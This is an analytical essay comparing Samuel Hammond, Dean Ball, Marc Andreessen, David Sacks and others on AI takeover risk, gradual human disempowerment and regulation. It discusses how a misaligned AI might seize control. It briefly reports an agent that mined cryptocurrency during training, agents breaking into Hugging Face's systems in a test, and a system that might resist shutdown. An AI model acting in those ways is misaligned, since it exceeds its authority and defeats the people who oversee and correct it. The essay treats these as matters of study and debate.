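| The danger justifies preventive action now | Yes, for frontier laboratories: tests, disclosures and more oversight | Opposes mandatory standards for now, and would like independent experts to check laboratories |

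Hammond and Ball both doubt that an AI will take over the world, but they would react differently if one company suddenly had a superintelligence far ahead of everyone else's. Ball thinks the obstacles to a takeover would stop even that system. Hammond's reassurance in 2025 would be much weaker in that case, because it assumed that many people would have powerful AI. This is probably why he can be relaxed about present models and still call creating a superintelligence inherently dangerous.

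It also helps explain why Hammond is more willing than Ball to regulate the AI labs. If safety depends mainly on nobody building a single overwhelming system, the government has to know what the few companies that could build one are doing. Ball expects the rest of the world to provide most of the protection, so he has less need for an early warning.

The comparison can't show how far apart they are, because Hammond gives no figure for the risk of a takeover. Either 1 percent or 10 percent would be consistent with the table.

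### FAI itself, and its other writers

FAI has an open voice policy, so Hammond's statements do not commit the organisation to his views. Its website reproduces his Politico essay and hosts the longer follow-up, which he wrote in the first person.

The site also carries an essay from the magazine Arena with a very different message. It argues that no other general-purpose technology has entered society with "such obsession over its risks", and that this "isn't healthy". The complaint covers fears about misinformation and discrimination as well as extinction. The essay's main question is what benefits would make the risks worth bearing, and it praises Anthropic's Dario Amodei for trying to describe them. It doesn't start from the claim that a takeover is impossible. It also mentions people who consider catastrophic risk "hype" or "marketing", a group Hammond left out of his 2023 summary of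 expert opinion.

The two essays are better read as articles that FAI chose to share than as FAI policy. As policy, they would commit FAI to the view that AI is an enormous threat and also that people talk too much about threats. Neither essay shows what FAI's other staff believe about misalignment.

FAI has brought the subject of superintelligence to conservatives who might not otherwise discuss it. Hammond recalled that at the group's tenth-anniversary gala, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a choice to Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank. Patel said superintelligence might raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might also lead quickly to a "post-human" branch of evolution. Roberts was delighted by the growth but, as a Christian, didn't want to become post-human. He objected to what people might turn into, and that would trouble him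 even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

FAI's policy work needs similar care, because government consultations often set the topic of the replies. In February 2025, officials asked for "priority policy actions" for the AI Action Plan that would strengthen American AI dominance and spare companies unnecessary burdens, according to the notice posted by NITRD, a federal office for computing research. Hammond and a colleague were answering that request, so even a reply that never mentioned AI takeover would be weak evidence that they dismissed the risk.

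## Could people lose control without any AI rebelling?

Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball both think so, and by 2025 this seemed to worry them more than a rogue machine did. Hammond's fullest account is *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays on FAI's blog. "Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep order. Hammond complained that discussions of AI safety mostly focus on AI's direct effects, and he called the neglect of its effects on institutions "an enormous blind spot". Early discussions of internet safety dealt with identity theft and child exploitation, but he thinks the internet's effects on politics, such as the Arab Spring revolts, turned out to matter more.

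### Cheap powers and slow institutions

In the first essay, Hammond imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing. People might spot a friend's tumour early, but they would also lose their privacy. They could get used to nudity, line their walls and underwear with lead, or ask the government to ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. They wouldn't all agree not to wear the glasses, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do.

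Hammond says this is barely a metaphor. AI can already identify people by their walk, work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys, and detect bodies from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals. His argument about what follows has five steps:

1. Such abilities become cheap, and a small number of people misuse them.
2. Everyone else has to take precautions. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans have a peanut allergy, he notes, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts.
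3. Liberal governments provide too little protection, because they adopt AI slowly and constitutional rights limit how they may use it.
4. People buy protection from private organisations, which face fewer limits.
5. Governments lose functions and authority. They either keep shrinking or try to regain control by watching everyone.

A near-perfect AI lie detector illustrates the advantage private organisations have over government. The police might never be allowed to use it on a suspect, because the Fifth Amendment lets him refuse to incriminate himself. But an employer could secretly run it on a video of a job interview. American law already restricts lie detector tests at work, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce that rule against software that needs only a recording.

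Institutions could also fail without any misuse, as courts might if they received too many legitimate lawsuits. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025 that if everyone had an AI lawyer, people could sue one another constantly and overwhelm courts that still employ human stenographers. He compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with requests until it stops responding.

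Private companies might then take over the work, as Uber and Lyft did with taxis. In the third essay, Hammond says taxis' share of trips in places like New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. The rules of the trade passed from a public commission to private platforms with their own rating systems.

This example shows how quickly a public body can lose its purpose, but New York didn't collapse, and many passengers preferred the new service. Courts and police are also harder to replace than taxi commissions, since private companies rely on them to enforce contracts and protect property. Hammond answers that companies will sell arbitration and security too, and that more people will buy them as AI lowers costs and increases wealth.

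In the same essay, he follows this idea to the 2040s, assuming that the American government hardly changes. Tax revenues fall, regulators lose track of the economy, and the United States survives mainly as scattered local jurisdictions, some flourishing. He offers this as informed speculation for planning, not a firm prediction. In his scenario, alignment gets easier as models grow, and the biggest models are "eminently controllable". The government loses control of the country even though the AI systems do what their users ask.

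### The narrow path

Hammond takes the idea of a narrow path from *The Narrow Corridor*, a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and society. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and it can't protect its citizens if it is too weak itself. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, where power is widely dispersed but the law works, with Afghanistan, where a weak state gave the Taliban an opening to impose order by force.

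AI could upset this balance in either direction. Security agencies can collect and analyse far more information, while private individuals may gain abilities that only an intelligence service used to have. To stay in the corridor, the state and society would have to grow stronger at about the same rate. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) call a state that becomes too strong relative to society a "despotic Leviathan" and one that becomes too weak an "absent Leviathan".

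A society could have both disorder and surveillance, although the picture of a corridor, while useful, makes them look like opposites. In Hammond's scenario for the 2030s, neighbourhoods with failing public services combine hundreds of doorbell cameras into a private surveillance network. Residents would have little privacy and no effective national government to complain to.

Disorder can also lead to surveillance. Hammond thinks Americans overreacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then kept the new security measures after their fear had faded. In 2025 he said that "some kind of surveillance state" was probably inevitable, and that the open questions were who would govern it and what limits it would have.

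Ball has explained why surveillance could spread without any new law. In a 2026 interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he said the American government generally can't collect citizens' private data without a warrant, but can often buy data from companies and analyse it. Until now, ordinary people had some protection because analysts were expensive.

As an invented example, suppose an analyst needs a week and $2,000 to reconstruct one person's movements. Doing this for a million people would cost $2 billion. If an AI agent could do it for 20 cents a person, the same work would cost $200,000.

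On WBUR in April 2026, Ball also made an argument similar to Hammond's about why governments might lose their functions. He said cities have zoning rules partly because property owners can't all negotiate with one another, but their AI agents might be able to. He thought the large regulatory state that grew out of the New Deal was ending, for cultural and political as well as technological reasons. He hoped for a new founding of the republic and feared "an imperial presidency".

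### A force that people don't steer

Ball told 80,000 Hours that AIs might become a "meta character" in world history, as the market already is. Journalists write that the bond market is protesting against a tariff, although "the market" is only many people buying and selling. Still, economists can model its incentives, and presidents have to take it into account. Ball guessed that people would only partly determine what the new character is like, whether or not they solved alignment.

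He wasn't sure this counted as losing control. In one sense, he said, people lost control of technology 200 or even 50,000 years ago, since nobody decides where it will lead. The iPhone's inventors could predict that people would carry web browsers, but not that Uber would follow.

The comparison with the market is only partly reassuring. Nobody controls the market, but it depends on people as workers and customers, so they have to get something in return. AI systems that did most of the work might not depend on people in the same way.

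Ball expects the economy to be much larger in 2040, but doesn't think that growth will protect people's wellbeing or agency by default. For most of the history of capitalism, he said, economic growth was a decent guide to human wellbeing because labour and capital were in balance. Owners needed workers, so workers could bargain for part of the gains. He called this harmony "technologically contingent", meaning that a different technology could end it.

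In the dark version Ball described, AI does nearly all the mental work. A few people own the companies, a few more argue at the top of government, and some collect fees because a rule still requires a human, such as a lawyer who must appear in court. Everyone else does work that people can still do for one another, such as home care, religious work or sex work. As a precedent, Ball cited the invention of farming, which he believes left people shorter and worse fed for a very long time while landowners gained. He acknowledged that historians dispute this.

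He also worries about the size of the companies. If OpenAI were worth $50 trillion, he said, it would be "a really big problem for us". He compared this with South Korea, where he recalled that roughly 30 families own companies that produce about 60 percent of national output. A firm that large could have more political influence than the public without breaking a law, because politicians would depend on it for jobs, taxes and essential services.

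Ball's main remedy was open-source AI, models that anyone can download and run. He said he entered the field partly to defend it as a check on this kind of power, though in public he talked more about innovation because that argument made more sense to people. Hammond also regards open models as a check on monopoly, but he warned in 2023 that releasing dangerous abilities faster than defences can adapt might provoke the crackdown that open-source advocates fear. Spreading AI widely therefore reduces the danger that worries Ball most, but it can increase the disorder that worries Hammond. Ball acknowledged that he might be wrong about open source altogether.

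In the interview transcript, Wiblin complains that nobody has described an attractive, stable society after superintelligence, and Ball doesn't dispute it. When Wiblin later suggests that people might lose the power to defend their interests, Ball replies, "I am fearful of that for sure." Wiblin's summary of the interview attributes the first complaint to Ball, as something he finds "very troubling."

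Ball said he didn't have all the answers, but he wanted to preserve liberty, agency and private property. He expected a good future to be a strange mixture of old and new traditions. Naming values to protect doesn't explain how a society would protect them once most people's work had lost its value, so the complaint also applies to Ball, though he didn't make it himself.

### When institutions no longer need people

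In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop similar worries into a general argument. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought to function. They think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

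They start with the economy. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and wages have made up about 60 percent of national output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their labour. When AI becomes cheaper and better, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them. Workers also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers rely on AI even more.

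The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of economic power shrinks, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford basic needs. The figures below are invented and start from an economy that produces 100 units.

| Situation | Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Relative disempowerment | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
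| Absolute disempowerment | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |

In the second row, workers have twice as much money but much less say in what the economy produces. In the third, the economy has grown tenfold and workers' income has halved. Data centres and robots might also bid up the cost of land and energy that people need.

The same reasoning applies to governments. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Some states that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. In culture, harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves wouldn't have that limit.

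Kulveit and colleagues also argue that one institution can't easily make up for another's failure. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the state for money and the state would no longer need their taxes. This partly supports Ball's emphasis on private property, since people with their own assets would rely less on officials. But many people own very little, and a government that no longer needs its citizens could seize what they have.

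Ball's account of labour and capital is very close to this one, and the clearest disagreement is about government. Ball hopes AI will automate the bureaucracy and leave a small government, as in the 18th century, to make only the political decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the same arrangement as a danger, because politicians would decide only in name while AI systems advised them, drafted the laws and carried them out. Which description fits would depend on whether the politicians could still understand what the systems were doing and overrule them.

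Hammond differs more from Kulveit and colleagues. He expects liberal governments to weaken relative to private organisations, and in his scenario some individuals become as powerful as today's large corporations. Kulveit and colleagues think that states could become stronger and stop needing their citizens, and that even the owners of AI systems might lose influence because the systems work too fast to supervise.

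Some historical evidence counts against the *Gradual Disempowerment* argument. Wages kept their share of output through a century of automation because workers moved into new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could do the new jobs as well. The comparison with oil states is also inconclusive, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still taxes its citizens, so its example is a better argument for strengthening institutions early than for ignoring the danger.

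*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving while people lose influence. If the disorder Hammond fears disrupted the supply of chips or electricity, AI progress might stall and employers would need people again.

### Can Ball expect this and still put takeover at 0.01 percent?

Ball's 0.01 percent estimate covers AI systems that take control and kill large numbers of people. If people hand over their work and decisions step by step, and every system does what its owner asks, no takeover has happened, so Ball could think this outcome as likely as not without raising his estimate.

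But one event can make the other more likely, as in Wiblin's example of a coup by an AI system that already runs most of a country's military. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. An automated army removes that protection, whether the orders come from a dictator or from a misaligned system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, includes the connection in its definition of gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

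At the end of Hammond's scenario, around 2045, engineers in a self-governing Californian city finish training a possible superintelligence. They know the danger and want to switch it on anyway, and no government is strong enough to stop them. He concludes that even if the earlier stages of AI don't kill everyone, they may add to existential risk by "upending the very institutions we'll need" later.

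Ball hasn't said how likely he thinks deep dependence on AI is. If he put it at 50 percent, his takeover estimate would set a limit on how dangerous he could think a dependent society is:

P(takeover | dependence) ≤ 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 1 in 5,000

If he only meant that a takeover was a little under 1 percent likely, the limit would be about 1 in 50, which is much easier to defend.

To defend his figure of 1 in 5,000, Ball would need reasons that still hold in a society that depends on AI. Most of his usual reasons don't, because AI systems in such a society would already manage the money and do the work and much of the oversight. His point that connecting AI to the physical world will take decades doesn't help either, because that connection is a large part of a gradual loss of control.

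Ball replies that people will stop short of complete dependence. He thinks forecasters jump too quickly to extremes in which AI runs everything, and that the risks along the way are more realistic. He said people would want to keep "at least the illusion of human control" over organisations, and that whether to fight a war and how to end it would remain political choices. He is right that a military can use AI for most of its planning without giving it command. But an illusion of control wouldn't stop a coup, and a country that limited its dependence on AI might fear losing to one that didn't.

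He could also extend his argument that a power-seeking AI would prefer trade to violence. A system that already ran most of the economy would have little to gain from killing people, so a deadly takeover might remain very unlikely even in a dependent society. This would make his two views consistent, but people would still be unable to correct the system or shut it down.

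## How does this differ from outright dismissal on the tech right?

Ball thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely, but he takes the idea seriously enough to imagine a misaligned superintelligence and ask what would stop it. Several people on the right with more power than Ball dismiss the idea without considering such a scenario. Marc Andreessen says that software can't want anything. David Sacks has said that the predictions of doom failed and that the people who make them have an agenda. Donald Trump calls the fear a hoax. Yet Sacks has also described a future AI that alarms him, and Elon Musk, who belongs to the same circle, puts the chance of extinction as high as 20 percent.

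### Andreessen's toaster

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later a16z, the venture firm on FAI's list of supporters and sponsors. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

In the essay, Andreessen (2023) writes that people own and control AI "like any other technology". AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his main argument, that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", meaning that it treats AI as a kind of thing it isn't. His reason is that AI, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival. He concludes that AI "doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". Fudzilla's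 *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023) also quotes him as saying that AI won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

A chess program isn't alive either and has no feelings about the game, but its opponent should still expect it to take an undefended queen. Misalignment requires a goal only in this sense. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, was misaligned without being alive. A toaster is a poor comparison because it does one thing when its owner presses the lever, while an AI agent receives a task and chooses the steps itself.

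Andreessen's argument from evolution is stronger. Animals fear death because ancestors that didn't fear it left fewer descendants, and language models have no such ancestry. Ball made a similar point in 2024, but he concluded only that AI would be less prone to violence than people are. Andreessen concludes that AI can't have goals, which doesn't follow. A system might resist a shutdown without fearing death, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

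*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to Andreessen from another venture firm, Point Nine, complains that he mostly psychoanalyses the people who worry and hardly addresses the danger.

He doesn't seem to have withdrawn the argument. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile in Spider's Web, reports that on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2026 he called AI a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought. The profile also lists his seats on the president's science council and a Pentagon advisory body. It cites a New York Times count in which his firm and its two founders are the largest disclosed donors of the election cycle, at more than $115 million. These seats and donations give his toaster argument more influence in Washington than most arguments about AI have.

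### Predictions that didn't come true

Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's special adviser on AI, posted in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He said the doomers had expected one model to improve itself so quickly that it left every rival behind, but five American companies kept overtaking one another, and their best models performed about equally well. Open-source models, he said, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He added that models still needed people to give them context and check their output, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

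Much of this fairly described the summer of 2025, and Hammond had taken comfort from the same spread of power two months earlier. Sacks also acknowledged that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him.

But he was answering only one version of the fear. A warning with a date is easier to test. *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Musk predicted in 2024 that AI could surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025, which looks to have been too early. Someone who expects dangerous systems in the 2030s hasn't made that prediction and shouldn't be judged by it.

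The remark about objectives is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI system could pursue an objective that people gave it by a method they would never have approved. A taxi driver told to reach the airport by noon could do the same by driving on the sidewalk, even though the passenger set the objective.

A year later, Sacks wrote about such behaviour himself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In a September post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Sacks wrote that the market already punishes models that act in "unpredictable or unauthorized ways". He thought that after the Hugging Face break-in it was good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability, and added, "Call it alignment if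 you want."

This is close to Ball's argument that alignment is a powertrain rather than an airbag, and it has the same weakness. Customers can reject a model when they see it misbehave, but they can't respond to bad goals that haven't yet shown in its behaviour.

### Who gains from the fear

One heading in Andreessen's essay is "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI". The phrase comes from the economics of regulation. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol on Sundays. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit if regulation kept out their competitors.

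Sacks has spent more time on those who might gain from AI regulation. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recalls that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve a company's own interests. A month later Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) describes this as an alleged $1 billion plot by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the work on catastrophic AI risk.

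Companies do lobby for rules that hurt their rivals, so it is sensible to ask who would gain from a particular regulation. But the answer is weak evidence about the danger, because people can profit from fear of a real danger, as sellers of fire extinguishers do. Investors in AI also have a financial reason to call it safe, so by the same standard readers would have to discount Andreessen and Sacks. Sacks's firm had invested in Musk's company xAI before he moved to sell the stake.

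FAI doesn't fit the theory of a funded campaign well. Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders Sacks's allies complain about, recommended grants for FAI's work on AI safety, yet Ball and Hammond oppose most proposals to restrain AI. The grants may have paid for work that their funders liked, but they clearly didn't fill FAI with people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

### The fear as a religion

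Andreessen also compared the people who fear AI to a cult, and placed them in a long Western tradition of sects that expect the end of the world. Some people who worry about superintelligence do speak of an approaching day of judgment, of the few who understand it and the many who refuse to listen. But a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, since an astronomer who found a large asteroid on course for the Earth would also sound much like a prophet.

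Hammond applies the religious comparison to the other side. He is troubled by the believers in Silicon Valley who want to build a "sky god". In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark said that faith leaders had signed the call for a ban partly because they already believed in a God and saw no reason to help atheists build a new one. If both the builders and their critics look religious, the comparison can't show which of them is right.

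Effective accelerationism (e/acc) shows that someone can welcome superintelligence without thinking it is safe for people. The movement, whose name is a play on effective altruism, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its founders describe the growth of intelligence and energy use as something close to a law of nature, which people should help along. They also declared no particular loyalty to biological life as the form intelligence must take.

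A person who holds that view can accept that machines may replace humanity but deny that this would be a tragedy. No experiment on deceptive models will change his mind, because he and Tegmark disagree about what is worth preserving. Andreessen has publicly sided with the movement, but in his essay he promises a technology that people will continue to control. Ball, who told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to preserve human liberty and agency, is much closer to Tegmark on this question than to Verdon.

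### Sacks and the new species

Tegmark told Ball that many people who love AI tools find the idea of "losing control of Earth to a new robot species" dystopian, "including David Sacks no less". Sacks's own statements partly support this.

Goldman reports that Sacks apparently deleted some old posts in which he found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's mission to create AGI. He had written that, to the extent the mission might succeed, "it's a reason for concern". In May 2025 he told his co-hosts on the All-In podcast that a superintelligence that grows "beyond our control" was a legitimate worry, though he thought others had hyped it to a level "there's simply no evidence for". So in the same months that he attacked the doomers, Sacks disputed how likely and how near the danger was, but did not dispute that it could exist.

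In a statement about Anthropic that circulated on X in December 2026, and that Freedom Bunker reproduces, Sacks says his "biggest worry" is a company that trains a superintelligence "to think of itself as a new species". It would believe that it had moral status, might have feelings, and was free to reject instructions from people, including its creator. He says this "seems like a recipe for Frankenstein".

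Sacks also fears losing control, but for a different reason than Tegmark. Tegmark worries that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, however hard its makers try, while Sacks worries that its makers will deliberately teach it independence. A model trained to refuse orders would be doing what its makers intended when it refused them. It would be aligned in the narrow sense, but people might still be unable to stop it.

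Others in the industry have voiced related concerns. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic*, Sam Altman of OpenAI called surrendering human judgment to AI models "a real safety issue", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft warned against treating AI as if it had feelings.

Here Sacks is more alarmed than Ball. Ball praised Claude for being virtuous and not just compliant, and took this as a sign that alignment was working. Sacks thinks the problem starts when a model is no longer merely compliant. Both reactions are reasonable. A virtuous model would refuse to help a tyrant and an obedient one would not, but people could correct the obedient model if its training had gone wrong.

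### "Go ahead"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI laboratories to slow down, and Altman agreed. Sacks, who had left his White House post in May but still co-chaired the president's science council, told them to "go ahead". He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If they refused and kept demanding regulation, he would regard the call to slow down as an attempt at regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

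He went further in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He also said that the alarm was "becoming a panic", that the risks "can be managed", and that he didn't want development to stop. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he told Amodei to explain how Anthropic could make advanced AI safe or let someone else lead the company.

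Sacks is right that a man who says his product might end humanity owes the public an explanation for making it. But he overlooks why a company might want a rule instead of a promise, though he described the reason himself in 2025. Five companies keep overtaking one another, so if Anthropic stops for six months and the other four don't, Anthropic falls behind and the dangerous model arrives at about the same time. Sacks told CBS that if American companies paused, the Chinese would "race ahead", but he doesn't apply the same reasoning to companies in California.

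### Trump and Vance

Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a "hoax", NDTV reports, without saying which fears. In mid-September 2026 he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and said the industry already had enough regulation. "Hoax" is a stronger word than any of Sacks's, because it means that somebody made the danger up. It is also vaguer than the objection from Andreessen, who names the step in the argument that he thinks is wrong.

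Trump's other argument is about China. NDTV quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had likewise warned in January that pessimism could make America lose the race. This argument doesn't depend on AI being safe. A president could put the risk of a takeover at 5 percent and still race if he thought a Chinese victory was more likely and nearly as bad, but he would have to compare the two dangers, which is harder than calling one of them a hoax.

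Vice President JD Vance has never gone as far as Trump. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules that mostly serve themselves. He argued about priorities and motives, and didn't claim that superintelligence would be harmless.

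Three months later Vance sounded less sure. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He had also read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI takeover follows a race between the two countries. His Paris speech is therefore weak evidence that he dismisses the risk.

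### People who accept the danger, or leave it open

Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and may not count as part of the tech right. In the institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he attacks proposals for the government to own part of the AI companies, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a 50 percent stake and the smaller stakes that officials in Trump's administration have reportedly discussed. He also calls global bans on AI development extreme.

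Thierer's reasons are about government. He argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that officials who own shares in AI companies would end up choosing the winners. He thinks regulations that apply to everyone, for example, would be a more sensible way to deal with concerns about AI. These arguments don't depend on whether a misaligned AI could take over. It would be wrong to count Thierer or Ball as a denier of that risk just because he opposes AI regulation.

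Musk accepts the danger outright. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He supported SB 1047, a failed California bill to regulate the largest models, and in September 2026 he broadly backed Amodei's call to slow down. Tegmark told Ball that Musk had described a meeting with senior Chinese officials in 2023. By that account, Musk warned them that a superintelligence built by a Chinese company would run China in place of the Communist Party.

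Musk, the most worried member of the tech right, has also invested heavily in AI and owns a company that is trying to build very powerful systems. Andreessen has invested heavily in AI too, but he finds the fear of it ridiculous. One can therefore infer little about a person's view of the risk from his politics or his investments.

### The five claims, side by side

The table compares two of the dismissers with FAI's two writers. Dates matter most in Sacks's column because his statements vary the most.

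| Claim | Andreessen | Sacks | Hammond | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is likely soon | No statement found | Called AGI overhyped in 2025. In 2026 he told companies they could agree not to build superintelligence | AGI is near, but superintelligence is a choice | Yes, 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years |
| AI can acquire unintended goals | No. AI has no goals | Said in 2025 that models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives | Yes | Yes. Developers have probably built many such systems |
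| It may deceive or seek power | No. It isn't alive and wants nothing | On deception, no statement found. Accepts that some models act without authorisation | Yes, but people can overcome the problem | Says little about deception. Expects a power-seeking AI to prefer trade |
| It could succeed in taking control | No. People control it | A legitimate worry, but hyped beyond the evidence | Possible in 2023. In 2025 he expected rogue incidents but no single AI in charge | Almost certainly not |
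| The danger justifies preventive action now | No. He called the alarm a "hysterical freakout" | Companies should slow down by themselves if they see a serious risk | Yes, for frontier laboratories | Opposes mandatory standards for now, but wants independent checks |

Andreessen and Ball disagree about facts, starting with the second claim. Andreessen rejects it, so he never has to consider how a misaligned AI would get money or fool a bank. Ball accepts it and bases nearly all of his argument on the fourth claim. He also expects superintelligence within 20 years, whereas in 2025 Sacks thought even AGI was overhyped.

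Much more of the difference between Ball and the Sacks of September 2026 is tone. Sacks says the risks "can be managed", and Ball expects people to "muddle through well enough". Both trust customers to demand reliable models. In the debate Ball said he hadn't seen persuasive evidence of how extinction would mechanically work, which is a politer version of what Sacks said on his podcast. But Sacks suspects a psyop, while Ball argued with Tegmark for an hour and a half and conceded several points. Ball's manner makes it easier to find out where he might be wrong, but it doesn't mean he considers a takeover any more likely.

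They also both oppose an agency that would have to approve powerful models before release. Sacks calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicts that China would win while the models waited. Ball fears that it would block useful technology and make tyranny more likely. Thierer and Trump could also be counted among the agency's opponents.

These writers' premises determine which new evidence would undermine their arguments. If researchers proved that a model had kept a secret goal for a year and lied to protect it, that would refute Andreessen's argument but not Ball's, because Ball already assumes that a misaligned superintelligence might exist. Most of Ball's case would fail if an AI system earned billions of dollars, recruited engineers who knew a chip factory's secrets, and got past every official who checked its work. If one company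 pulled years ahead of all the others, Sacks would lose his main argument from 2025, and Hammond would lose much of his reason for reassurance.

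## What action do they think the risk justifies, and has evidence changed their minds?

Ball opposes a ban on superintelligence, and Hammond wants closer oversight of the few companies that might build it. It is hard to tell from these positions alone how likely either man thinks an AI takeover is, because someone worried about a takeover might still oppose a law he expects to fail. Their reasons are more informative. Some of Ball's arguments make sense only if a takeover is unlikely, though others would hold either way.

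### The case against a ban

The statement that Ball and Tegmark debated calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Tegmark told Shapira that America has more rules for sandwiches than for superintelligence. He wanted AI companies to have to satisfy independent experts first, as the makers of drugs and aircraft do.

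Ball's first objection was that a law would have to define superintelligence. He thought a definition broad enough to include the systems Tegmark fears would probably also include a future model that solves mathematics and outperforms every lawyer and programmer but isn't especially dangerous. In practice, he expected legislators to allow the next model and ban the one after it because it sounded too frightening.

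He also argued that theory alone cannot establish that superintelligence is safe. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a confined setting. A ban that lasted until scientists agreed might therefore prevent the research they needed to reach agreement.

The law could make an exception for that research, but then only an approved group could do it. Ball said this would create a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide cartel run by governments, which might itself be dangerous. He also doubted that enough countries would cooperate.

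This last argument also counts against Hammond's 2023 plan, which would have moved the riskiest training runs into government data centres. Hammond later moved closer to Ball's view, calling a secret government site "very dangerous". But a law could avoid both a monopoly and unregulated development by licensing several competing laboratories and requiring inspections of them all. Researchers can also learn a good deal from weaker models.

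These objections don't depend on Ball's very low estimate of the risk. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 30 percent could accept all of them and still prefer a clumsy ban to no ban.

### An "FDA for AI"

Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, makes companies measure a drug's side effects and lets independent experts weigh them against the benefits. It has no special rule against drugs that cause missing limbs, because the next bad drug might damage the kidneys instead. Legislators could likewise list the harms they won't accept from AI and require each company to show that its system won't cause them.

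He said the statement was deliberately vague. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before experts worked out the exact definitions, and he hoped the same would happen with superintelligence.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban, and said in his closing statement that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban. But he objected to licensing too. Aviation regulators check smaller things, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. Ball asked what the equivalent checks would be for a system that can do almost anything.

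If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a superintelligence, then requiring such a case amounts to a ban. Ball sees this as an argument against the requirement, while Tegmark thinks nobody should be building a superintelligence if they can't make a convincing case that it is safe.

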